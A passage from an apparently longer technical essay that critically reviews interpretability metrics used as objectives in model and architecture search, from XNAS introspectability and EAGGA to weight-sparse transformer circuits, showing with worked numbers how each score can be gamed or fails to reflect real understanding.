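Time limits affected the explainable boosting machine as well. In some runs it couldn't finish its initial set of trials in eight hours, so the researchers used its default settings. It also had no monotonicity constraints at the time. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) attributed this to its design, which fits single effects and interactions in separate stages. The developers added constraints in March 2024, according to InterpretML's *Releases* (2024), so a new comparison could be fairer to it.

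An XGBoost search that optimised all four objectives, but did not evolve groups or constraints, was a stronger baseline. EAGGA usually equalled or beat its hypervolume, and did worse only on tasks with few features. This suggests that the constraints help the search find simple models, as well as making them easier to score.

### Five features or thirty-one

One task was to predict days with high ozone from 72 features, mostly weather measurements. These are some of the models from one run. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a random high-ozone day above a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

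| Model | Accuracy | Features used | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGGA, fewest features | 0.802 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| EAGGA, no interactions | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| EAGGA, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | 14.8% | 31 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0% | 0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.902 | 72 | 0.8% | 72 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |

The five-feature model looks like a real gain. A person could learn everything the model does by studying five plots, four of which only rise or only fall.

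The most accurate EAGGA model uses 31 of the 72 features and has an interaction share of 14.8%. The 72 features form 2,556 pairs, so that share is 378 pairs, exactly the number that 28 features form. The only grouping that fits therefore puts 28 of the model's 31 features in a single interacting group. None of the features has a monotonicity constraint. The model is still simpler than unconstrained XGBoost, but plots of single features would describe it poorly.

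### What low scores leave out

Even a model with low values on all three measures can be complex, partly because the measures don't include the number of trees, which could reach 5,000. A monotone effect built from that many trees may be a step function with hundreds of uneven steps. The lender would know that more income never raises the risk, but not whether another thousand euros would lower it noticeably.

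A constraint can also make a model monotone without making it easier to inspect. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ordinary neural network, which is usually not monotone. In a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, up to half of the cars had a counterexample, such as an otherwise identical but heavier car for which the network predicted better mileage. The method corrects each prediction as it is made. For a house with three rooms, for instance, a solver finds the highest price the network predicts for an otherwise identical house with three rooms or fewer, and the method returns that price.

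This guarantees monotonicity with little loss of accuracy. With three constrained features, the squared error on the car data rose from 9.33 to 9.63. But Sivaraman and colleagues remark that it seems impossible even to write the repaired function compactly. The share of non-monotone features would fall, but the model would still contain the whole network and would also need a solver.

The measures also depend on what the columns contain. Suppose an analyst trains an unconstrained XGBoost model on the lender's four features and adds its output to the table as a fifth column. A new model that just outputs this column uses one feature of five, has no interactions and is perfectly monotone. It scores almost as well as possible on all three measures and is exactly as accurate as the XGBoost model. EAGGA can't build such a column, because it only selects from the columns it receives. But many real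 tables contain credit scores and similar indices computed from many variables, and a search for few features will tend to choose them.

Schneider and colleagues say domain experts must check whether the chosen features, interactions and constraints make sense. They did not test whether people understood the models better, so the benchmark has no independent check of the interpretability score.

### The price of interpretability

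Two models can also have identical counts but differ in how easy they are to explain. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) assume that people take in a model piece by piece. They describe a model as a path of small steps, such as adding or changing one coefficient, and consider a path more interpretable if it is short and the partial models along it are accurate.

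In their example, a linear model predicts a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both measurements rescaled, and has a squared error of 0.25. Presenting the height term first gives a partial model with an error of 1.13. Presenting the weight term first gives one that predicts lower ages for heavier children and has an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from using no features. Counting features can't distinguish the two explanations because both end with the same two-feature model.

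Bertsimas and colleagues score a path by adding up the errors *c* of its partial models *m*, with a weight that depends on the step:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^k\,c(m_k)$$

A model's score is that of its best path. With γ = 1, the path that starts with height scores 1.38 and the one that starts with weight scores 4.99. When γ is very large, the score mostly reflects the number of steps, which for linear models amounts to sparsity, and when it is very small, the early steps matter most.

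The price of interpretability is then the accuracy a designer gives up for a better interpretability score, and the Pareto front between accuracy and that score shows this tradeoff. In the example, using the best height-only model as the first step cuts that step's error from 1.13 to 0.42, but the best model reachable in one more step has an error of 0.39 instead of 0.25. The accuracy given up therefore depends on γ as well as on the data, and it would change under a different definition of interpretability.

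Bertsimas and colleagues also updated a model that predicted Californian schools' test scores from only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Four steps reduced its error from 0.122 to 0.097, close to the best possible 0.095. Adding district income left the error unchanged but set up a correction to the lunch coefficient at the next step. They assumed, but did not test, that readers find such a path easier to follow.

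### NSGA-II on generalised additive models

A generalised additive model rules out interactions altogether:

$$y=\beta_0+\sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

Each *f* is a curve for one feature, so a reader can study the plots one at a time and add up the results. The designer still has to decide which features to include and how flexible each curve should be. Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, leave these decisions to NSGA-II, with 80 candidates and 50 generations. For each feature, the search chooses no effect, a straight line or a flexible curve. The objectives are prediction error and a complexity penalty:

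$$C=0.7\,U+0.3\,S$$

*S* is the share of features used. *U* is the average width of the curves' 95% confidence intervals, relative to the range of the target.

They tested the method on Californian house prices, with eight features and five random seeds. These are the averages over the seeds, with error in units of $100,000:

| Model | Test error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, lowest error | 0.652 | 0.280 |
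| NSGA-II, middle of the front | 0.683 | 0.114 |
| NSGA-II, lowest penalty | 0.734 | 0.051 |
| Standard additive model | 0.673 | 0.440 |

The lowest-error model beat the standard one on both objectives with every seed. The standard model's penalty of 0.44 was easy to beat, though, because 0.30 of it came from using flexible curves for all eight features.

Most of the penalty's weight is on *U*, which measures statistical certainty, not readability. With enough data, even a wiggly curve has a narrow interval. Because *U* is an average, adding a feature can also lower the penalty. A model with one curve whose interval has width 0.2 has a penalty of 0.178. If the search adds a second, nearly flat curve with an interval close to zero, the average width halves and the penalty falls to about 0.145, although the reader now has two plots to study.

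Shankar and Cohen praise their models for having narrower intervals. They also praise the intervals that widen where data are scarce, because these show users that the model is uncertain there. But the search minimises interval width, so it selects against this widening.

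## Image networks scored by how far apart classes lie

A person can read a short rule or a plot of one feature's effect, but an image network has far too many weights to read one by one, and counting them reveals little about what the network has learned. Carmichael and colleagues therefore score the activity inside the network. Their system, XNAS ("explainable neural architecture search", 2021, revised 2023), uses NSGA-II to choose the structure of networks that classify images. The objectives are accuracy and "introspectability", which is high when images of different classes, such as cats and ships, produce very different activity inside the network.

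### Six choices per network

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns one grid of numbers into another, and the resulting numbers are the layer's activations. A convolution slides a small set of weights across the grid and responds to a pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. Average pooling replaces each number with the average of its neighbourhood and has no weights to learn. At the end, a softmax layer turns the numbers into a probability for each class.

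XNAS designs only a small building block called a cell, which the network repeats 15 times inside a fixed frame. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) defines the possible cells. Each has four points (an input, an output and two in between), and every point connects to every later one, making six connections. For each connection, the search picks one of five options: a large convolution, a small convolution, average pooling, copying the numbers unchanged, or dropping the connection. A cell is therefore a list of six integers, and the 5⁶ = 15,625 possible lists describe only 6,466 different networks.

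The search starts with 64 random cells. It trains a network for each one from scratch and measures both objectives on images kept out of training. NSGA-II then selects and breeds cells as usual, and each integer has a one-in-six chance of mutating. XNAS rejects cells it has already tried and cells whose input can't reach the output.

Carmichael and colleagues ran the search on three data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet-16-120 (tiny photographs from 120 classes). The CIFAR-10 search ran for 34 generations of 64 new cells each, or about 2,200 cells in total, which is 14% of the search space.

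This space is small enough to search exhaustively, without NSGA-II. Dong and Yang trained every cell in it and released the weights, so anyone could compute the introspectability of all 15,625 networks and draw the exact Pareto front. This would also show whether the score means the same thing among the best networks as it does across the whole space. Selection clearly matters for accuracy, since Dong and Yang found that accuracy on one set of images predicted accuracy on another well across all cells, but much less well among the best ones.

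### How introspectability works

To compute the score, XNAS feeds the network all the validation images of one class, records the activations of every layer, and joins them into one long list per image. It averages these lists to get a typical pattern for the class. It does the same for every class, measures the distance between each pair of patterns, and averages the distances:

$$\text{Introspectability}=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{c<k}D\left(\bar\Phi^{(c)},\bar\Phi^{(k)}\right),\qquad D(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

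Here *N* is the number of classes and Φ̄ is a class's average pattern. *D* is the cosine distance, which depends on the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

Suppose a network has two activations, which average (1, 0.8) for cats and (0.8, 1) for dogs. The cosine similarity between these averages is 1.6/1.64 = 0.98, so the distance is only 0.02. Carmichael and colleagues would call these two classes entangled, because someone looking at the activations could hardly tell which animal was in the picture. They want to help technical users, such as data scientists, find faults. This aim is much weaker than simulatability, because nobody could work out the network's answer to a new photograph by hand, however far apart the classes lie.

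The formula joins the activations from all layers into one list without rescaling them, so layers with more or larger activations count for more. On CIFAR-10, a layer in the first third of the network typically has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 activations, and one in the last third has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096. The early layers, which usually detect simple things like edges and colours, therefore tend to influence the score more than the later ones.

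The score also depends on where zero lies. If we subtract 0.9 from both activations in the example, cats average (0.1, −0.1) and dogs (−0.1, 0.1), and the distance rises from 0.02 to 2, the highest possible value. The activations are no easier to understand than before, and if the next step in the network is a weighted sum, it can add the 0.9 back and leave the predictions unchanged.

For ImageNet-16-120, Carmichael and colleagues multiply each distance by the similarity of the two class names in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The similarity is 1/(steps + 1), where "steps" is the length of the shortest path between the names. This is meant to penalise networks that put unlike classes close together, while tolerating closeness between similar ones. But the formula has the opposite effect. Suppose two apes are two steps apart (similarity 1/3), and an ape and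 an ox are eight steps apart (1/9). A sensible network might have a distance of 0.1 between the apes and 0.5 between the ape and the ox, which adds 0.1/3 + 0.5/9 = 0.09 to the total. A network that swaps the two distances, separating the apes but nearly merging the ape with the ox, adds 0.18.

### What the search found

The table compares three approaches. The first searched for accuracy alone, and the second for both accuracy and introspectability. The third also trained networks on the second search's Pareto front for introspectability, which made training far slower. The ImageNet scores use the WordNet version, so they aren't comparable with the others.

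| Data | Approach | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy only | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| | Both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| | Both, plus training | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.503 | 0.303 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| | Both, plus training | 87.7% | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.249 |
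| ImageNet-16-120 | Accuracy only | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |
| | Both, plus training | 47.4% | 39.0% | 0.380 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-10, the second objective raised the highest score from 0.328 to 0.552 and left the best accuracy at about 88%. The network that scored 0.552 and the one that reached 88% accuracy are at opposite ends of the front. Median accuracy fell by almost ten points because NSGA-II, by design, spread the population out towards high-scoring, inaccurate networks.

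The table doesn't show how accurate the high scorers were, but the hypervolumes allow a rough estimate. Measured from a score of zero and the 10% accuracy of random guessing, hypervolume rose from 0.237 to 0.293. If the two searches did equally well up to a score of 0.328, the highest that the accuracy-only search reached, the extra 0.056 comes from a strip of the front 0.224 wide, with an average height of 0.056/0.224 = 0.25. Accuracy along this part of the front would then average only about 35%. Even without the assumption, the average there can't be above 63%. So most of the added score range is of little use to anyone who needs a working classifier.

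On all three data sets, the networks on the Pareto front with higher interpretability scores had more pooling layers and fewer convolutions than the more accurate ones. They also had fewer weights, trained faster, and lost less accuracy from training to test images. Replacing convolutions with pooling would probably have these effects whether or not it made the networks easier to understand.

Pooling may raise the score because it passes on a blurred copy of the picture. XNAS first shifts the pixel values so that each colour averages zero over the data set. The average pictures of the ten classes then point in quite different directions, like the shifted cats and dogs above. If they were equally long and summed to zero, their mean distance would be 10/9, or 1.11, before the network had learned anything. Real photographs won't fit this exactly, but the raw pixels might well score higher than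 every network in the table. That would help explain why some networks had high introspectability but did no better than guessing. Computing the score for the pixels themselves would be an easy way to test this.

### The discarded block

Carmichael and colleagues concede that someone with access to the network could game the score. In their example, the person adds useless blocks after the final softmax layer, multiplies the blocks' output by zero, and uses a bypass to carry the real predictions to the end.

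Take the original cats and dogs, with a distance of 0.02, and add a block with two activations that average (5, 0) for cats and (0, 5) for dogs. The full patterns are now (1, 0.8, 5, 0) and (0.8, 1, 0, 5). The products still add up to 1.6, because the new activations are never both above zero, but the squared length of each list has grown from 1.64 to 26.64:

$$D=1-\frac{1.6}{26.64}=0.94$$

The predictions are identical, and so are the activations that produce them.

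Such a block is easy to build. After the softmax layer, the network has a probability for each class, close to (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog, so the block only has to multiply by five. A real network has many thousands of other activations, so the multiplier would have to be larger, but nothing in the formula limits it. The accuracy objective doesn't prevent this trick, which works best for accurate networks because their probabilities separate the classes most cleanly. In a search that allowed such blocks, adding one to the most accurate network could bring its score close to 1 and make it dominate every network without one on the CIFAR-10 front.

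XNAS can't find this trick, because the six integers only choose operations inside the cell, and every network ends with the same softmax layer. Many other architecture searches let mutations add layers or branches, so they could find it if they used introspectability as an objective.

The fixed search space does allow a milder version. A convolution can lead to a point in the cell whose onward connections are all dropped, so its activations never affect the prediction. Of the 15,625 cells, 2,000 have a working path from input to output and at least one convolution that processes the image but whose output is never used. Dropped connections make up 24% of all choices on the CIFAR-10 front. The paper doesn't specify whether the score counts these unused activations. They would probably raise the score less than a block after the softmax layer would, because training never adjusts them to separate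 the classes.

Limiting what the search can build is a safer defence than counting only activations that influence the output. That rule would exclude discarded blocks, but a block multiplied by 0.001 instead of zero would still be counted and would change hardly any predictions.

### Finding mistakes with the same distances

Carmichael and colleagues ran several tests of whether high-scoring networks are more useful to an engineer. They first computed each class's average activation pattern on the training images. For a new image, they measured how far its activations were from the average pattern of the predicted class, and treated a small distance as high confidence. The usual measure of confidence is the softmax probability.

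They then checked how closely each kind of confidence tracked actual accuracy on CIFAR-10. The distances did better than softmax probabilities for networks with an introspectability above 0.18, and quickly got worse below that. Two further tests used the distances to look for errors:

- Removing the images with the lowest confidence improved accuracy more for high-scoring networks than for low-scoring ones.
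- After the researchers gave 20% of the images wrong labels, an engineer who inspected the least confident fifth would have found about 20% more of them with a high-scoring network.

These tests have some value because the score doesn't include mistakes or wrong labels, and the search didn't optimise for finding them. But the tests aren't an independent check, because they use distances between activations, as the score does. It isn't surprising that a method that relies on classes being far apart works better on networks selected for that separation.

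The comparison is also somewhat unfair to low-scoring networks. An engineer with such a network could use its softmax probabilities instead, which are the better guide for networks that score below 0.18. The first test also favours networks that make more mistakes, because it measures the gain in accuracy. A network that is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40 points when someone removes its errors, but one that is right 88% of the time can gain at most 12.

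A network with a discarded block might do reasonably well on these tests. The block's large activations, which are multiples of the softmax probabilities, would dominate the distances. The distances would therefore flag roughly the same images as the softmax probabilities, although the rest of the network would be as tangled as before.

The paper's appendices also test whether the classes that lie close together are the ones a network confuses. The correlation between closeness and confusion was 0.85 in high-scoring networks and 0.59 in low-scoring ones. In one network, the closest pair of classes was also often confused, so the researchers trained it for five more rounds with a strong incentive to push that pair apart. This reduced the confusion somewhat, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.6% over ten trials. They say the method is better at finding such faults than at fixing them. But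 an engineer needs labelled images to compute the class averages, and could more simply use those images to count the network's mistakes directly.

Carmichael and colleagues also plotted the activations. On CIFAR-10, the best-scoring network had visibly different patterns for different classes, while the worst-scoring one had nearly constant patterns. On MNIST, they could hardly see a difference. None of the tests involved people predicting or explaining what a network would do.

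### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. One of her arguments is that many problems have a huge number of different models that are almost as accurate as the best one. A set that large probably contains some simple models, and the difficulty is finding them. In a 2018 competition to predict credit risk, one team entered an additive model that people could read in full, and it was competitive with black boxes in accuracy.

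Carmichael and colleagues report a clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which became steeper from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-16-120. They note that this seems to contradict Rudin, but that they compared networks from a single search space, whereas Rudin compares different kinds of model. The trade-off among image networks can be steep even if a quite different model would be both accurate and easy to understand.

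This reply seems right, and there are further reasons to doubt that XNAS is strong evidence in the dispute. Rudin could accept every number in the table without changing her position. Every Pareto front with more than one model slopes, since otherwise one model would dominate another. The slope measures only how much accuracy falls in this space as this particular score improves. If introspectability rises mainly because pooling replaces convolutions, the experiment measures what happens to accuracy when a network has fewer convolutions.

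### Other architecture searches

Most multi-objective architecture searches have a simpler second goal. *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling* (2026) names network complexity as a common choice. A smaller network takes less compute to run, but a network with a million weights is no more readable than one with ten million.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Novel Cognitive Diagnosis Models via Evolutionary Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search*, did give NSGA-II an explicit interpretability objective. Their networks predict whether a student will answer an exercise correctly, and in doing so estimate which concepts the student has mastered. Each network is a tree of operations, with data about the student, the exercise and the concepts at its leaves. The score is

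$$\left(1-\frac{\text{depth}-1}{10}\right)+\frac{\text{leaves}}{200}+\left(0.001-\frac{\text{operations}}{20{,}000}\right)$$

Depth is meant to affect the score most, followed by the number of leaves and then the number of operations. Unusually, more leaves raise the score. Yang and colleagues reason that recent models in this field add inputs because this makes their performance easier to interpret. By contrast, Schneider and colleagues' measure, the share of features used, gets worse as a model uses more inputs.

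There are only three kinds of input, but a tree can use each of them repeatedly. A chain of three operations on one input scores 0.806. A full tree of the same depth, with seven operations and eight leaves, scores 0.841, even though at least five of its leaves must be repeats. A deeper tree can even score higher than a shallower one if it has enough leaves. A full tree five levels deep, with 32 leaves, scores 0.759, more than a chain of four operations on one input (0.706). The score also treats all operations alike, so multiplying by a whole matrix of trained weights counts the same as a minus sign. Some networks pass the tree's output through three further layers, which are left out of the score. Yang and colleagues justify this by constraining the layers to be monotone, so that greater proficiency never lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer. But a monotone model can still be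 very hard to inspect, as the repaired fuel-consumption network in the last section showed.

They report that the networks they found predicted significantly better than existing ones and were as interpretable as models designed by people. The claim about prediction is much easier to verify than the claim about interpretability.

#### Checking against known biology

In genomics, researchers can compare what a network has learned with known biology. Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge* for networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA or RNA. A protein often recognises a short pattern of letters, called a motif, which filters in the network's first convolution can learn to detect. The researchers' system, BioNAS, translates each filter into letter probabilities and measures the distance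 from each known motif to the closest filter.

BioNAS minimises a weighted sum of prediction error and this distance. On a simple simulated task with 216 possible networks, a moderate weight on known biology brought the filters much closer to the true motif with little or no loss of accuracy, but a very large weight reduced accuracy. Optimising for accuracy favoured filters 14 letters wide, while optimising for biological knowledge favoured 20, probably because a wider filter can hold a complete motif.

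The next experiment included a good test of whether the score had been gamed. The researchers simulated DNA containing three motifs but used only two of them to compute the score. They then compared 100 networks of the kinds BioNAS had chosen with 100 others that predicted equally well. The chosen networks matched the two known motifs better, as expected, but they also matched the hidden one better. The researchers got the same result when they hid each of the other two motifs instead.

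This is stronger evidence than the XNAS tests. The hidden motif played no part in selection, so a network couldn't have done well on it merely by fitting the two motifs in the score. But the check uses the same type of distance as the score and doesn't involve any readers. It shows that some filter resembles the motif, but not that the network relies on that filter.

#### Building interpretability in

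Other searches allow only models that the designers already consider interpretable and optimise accuracy alone, so there is no interpretability score for the search to exploit. Zijun Zhang, the lead researcher on BioNAS, later used this approach in Elektrum. *Interpretable neural architecture search and transfer learning* (Zhang, Lamson and colleagues, 2023) applied Elektrum to Cas9, a gene-editing protein that sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place. Every network in Elektrum's first search corresponds exactly to a set of equations for how quickly Cas9 moves from one state to the next before it cuts.

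On test-tube data, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary image-style networks from another architecture search, and they had roughly 240 times fewer weights. But networks with four, five or six states fitted the data about equally well, so a biologist can understand each mechanism and still not know which one is real.

The networks also did much worse in living cells. On one data set, their score for finding wrongly cut sites was 0.202, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.0006. Elektrum then ran a second search, which put a kinetic network inside a larger ordinary one, and the score rose to 0.364. The researchers froze the kinetic weights so that their meaning wouldn't change, but the larger network adjusts the kinetic network's inputs in ways that the equations don't describe. The complete model is therefore harder to interpret than the kinetic network alone.

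*Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks* (Li and King, 2023) does something similar for photographs. Its system, NASXNet, builds on ProtoPNet, an earlier design co-created by Rudin. Such a network compares patches of a new image with "prototypes", which are patches of training images, and bases its prediction on the similarities. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's wing resembles a sparrow's wing in the training data. NASXNet searches for a better feature extractor, the part of the network that converts patches into the numbers it compares. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

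| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a standard extractor | 95.9 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| NASXNet | 97.1 | 75.1 | 82.4 | 91.2 |
| The standard extractor's network without prototypes | 98.0 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 93.1 |

Li and King conclude that there may be no necessary trade-off between performance and interpretability. The results on three of the four data sets somewhat support this, with gaps of one or two points. On CIFAR-100, however, NASXNet is 12 points behind the ordinary network and hardly better than the earlier design.

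The network uses the prototypes to make its prediction, so the explanation is partly faithful. But it measures similarity using the numbers its extractor produces, and two patches can have similar numbers for reasons no person would notice. Li and King acknowledge that the extractor, which is the part their search designs, is still difficult to understand.

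## Language models trained with sparse weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. The researchers want to trace how such a network arrives at a prediction. They explore the Pareto front by hand instead of using NSGA-II. They train models of different sizes, force different shares of the weights to zero, and plot how well each model predicts text against how easy it seems to understand.

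Training a model takes a lot of compute, so few models are compared, and choosing among them puts little selection pressure on the score. The pressure comes from how the score is measured, because scoring a single model involves thousands of automatic searches for the smallest part of it that can still do a given task.

Modern language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads from the list and adds to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and neurons combine the numbers for one token into new ones. Before a layer reads the list, a step called layer normalisation rescales it to a standard size. This step affects the interpretability scores in two quite different projects.

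### Readable neurons and hidden features

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so it's hard to say what any one of them does. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network needs to represent more features of the text than it has neurons, and so spreads each feature over several shared neurons. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the function that computes the neurons' activations:

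$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns the values in *x* into shares that sum to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. If one neuron is at 4 and three others are at 0, the active neuron keeps nearly all of its activation. If all four are at 1, each drops to 1/4. A feature therefore produces a stronger output if it is represented by a single neuron rather than several.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at random neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron on about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or from 20 to 25 neurons out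 of 60, which could easily be chance.

On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. An extra layer normalisation after it removed this loss, but partly by letting models use features that are hard to detect. The function makes a feature that is spread over many neurons very small, and the normalisation scales it back up. Later layers can then use the feature, even though it is almost invisible to someone inspecting the neurons before normalisation. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated passages made up a much larger share of its weak firings after normalisation than before.

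Elhage and colleagues still considered the change an improvement, because they understood more neurons than before. But they later added that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for models optimised so that strong firings have a single meaning. Unlike most of the scores in earlier sections, the ratings were made by people, who worked blind. However, the raters saw only strong firings, which were the ones the new function had made easier to interpret.

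### Forcing weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train small transformers on Python code and limit how many weights, as well as activations, can be non-zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually lower the number allowed over the first half of training. The sparsest models keep only about one weight in 1,000. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

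With sparse weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. This makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many neurons or to use more neurons for it than necessary.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to see how the models work. Each task is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In a third, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

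### Finding the smallest circuit

A circuit is the part of a model that performs a task. It consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, which are the non-zero weights that connect them. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node a switch. Switching a node off, called mean ablation, fixes it at its average activation over ordinary code, so it no longer carries information about the current input.

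An optimiser then adjusts the switches to minimise a weighted sum of the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The goal is the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means it gives the right answer a probability of about $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%. The researchers retune the optimiser's settings for every model and task with 256 trial runs, or more than 5,000 runs per model for 20 tasks. The first runs usually give poor circuits, and the circuits are much better by the end of the tuning.

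The interpretability score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in these circuits. Compared with a dense model that predicted code about equally well, a sparse model had circuits roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

The score counts edges, so part of the 16-fold gap could simply follow from the sparse model having fewer weights. If five nodes in a dense model feed five others, the circuit has 25 edges, because a dense model connects every pair. A sparse circuit with the same ten nodes might have only six edges, so the sparse model would score much better even if it needed just as many nodes for the task.

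Varying the models produced a Pareto front between this score and the loss on ordinary code. When the researchers removed more weights from a model of fixed size, its circuits shrank and its predictions got worse. When they made the model larger but kept the same number of non-zero weights, its circuits shrank and its predictions improved. A larger model has more possible positions for those weights and fewer of them per neuron. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits bigger.

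The models on this front are still far from the ones people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### What a person can do with a circuit

Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, so they also worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

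A person can follow the whole circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which the model uses to close the string with the matching mark.

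The circuit for brackets led to a better test, which is whether the model makes the mistakes the circuit implies. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets if the average is above 0.15, and with one otherwise. A ten-token flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1, and a ten-token nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list has 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly treat it as flat. A stray open bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

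The complete model did make both mistakes, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. People had used the circuit to correctly predict the model's behavior on new inputs, which is an independent check that most of the earlier cases lack, though it covers only one circuit. The researchers picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and they report no similar attempt with a dense model, so we don't know how much of the 16-fold difference in size someone reading the circuits would notice.

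Mean ablation of everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task. They also tested whether the circuit is necessary by ablating it and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance collapsed, so the model needs those nodes. But a necessary node can still have a different function in the full model than in the circuit.

As a second measure, the researchers replaced the activations in a circuit with on/off values and checked whether it still worked. If it does, a reader needs to know only when each node is active, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but circuits generally withstood this replacement better in models with more non-zero weights. A designer who used this measure instead of circuit size would therefore prefer less sparse models.

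### Circuits for things the model doesn't do

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication. The fellow trained sparse and dense transformers on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Circuit size was measured in nodes, so the sparse models' circuits didn't count as smaller just for having fewer edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

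The fellow then tried a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. A normal language model would not continue a sentence this way, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so with more than 95% accuracy. The real task took about ten nodes, so the score partly distinguishes the two tasks. But 30 nodes is still small enough that someone who found the circuit would naturally conclude that the model has a mechanism for this behaviour.

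The result is less surprising given how many circuits the optimiser can choose from. There are about 10^57 ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000. Earlier researchers got good accuracy on image tasks by switching off parts of a network with random weights.

Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the complete model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still works because pruning kept only nodes that are nearly inactive on everything except names. Someone studying the circuit would therefore miss the step in which the model finds the name.

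Pruning changed what some nodes responded to. One was active on men's names in the complete model and on women's names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The clearest failure concerned sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". The fellow pruned on sentences in which the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can then succeed by using the gender of the first name, or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the gender of the second. Only the first method works if both people are men. The complete model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% in such same-gender sentences, against 89% in the others, so it must mostly use the first method. The fellow ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the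 resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in same-gender sentences.

These circuits reached the required loss and scored well, but they weren't faithful to the complete model. Using one to predict the model's output would have given the wrong answer on nearly every sentence with two men or two women. Neither size nor loss distinguishes them from the circuits that did generalise.

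### How normalisation helps a circuit cheat

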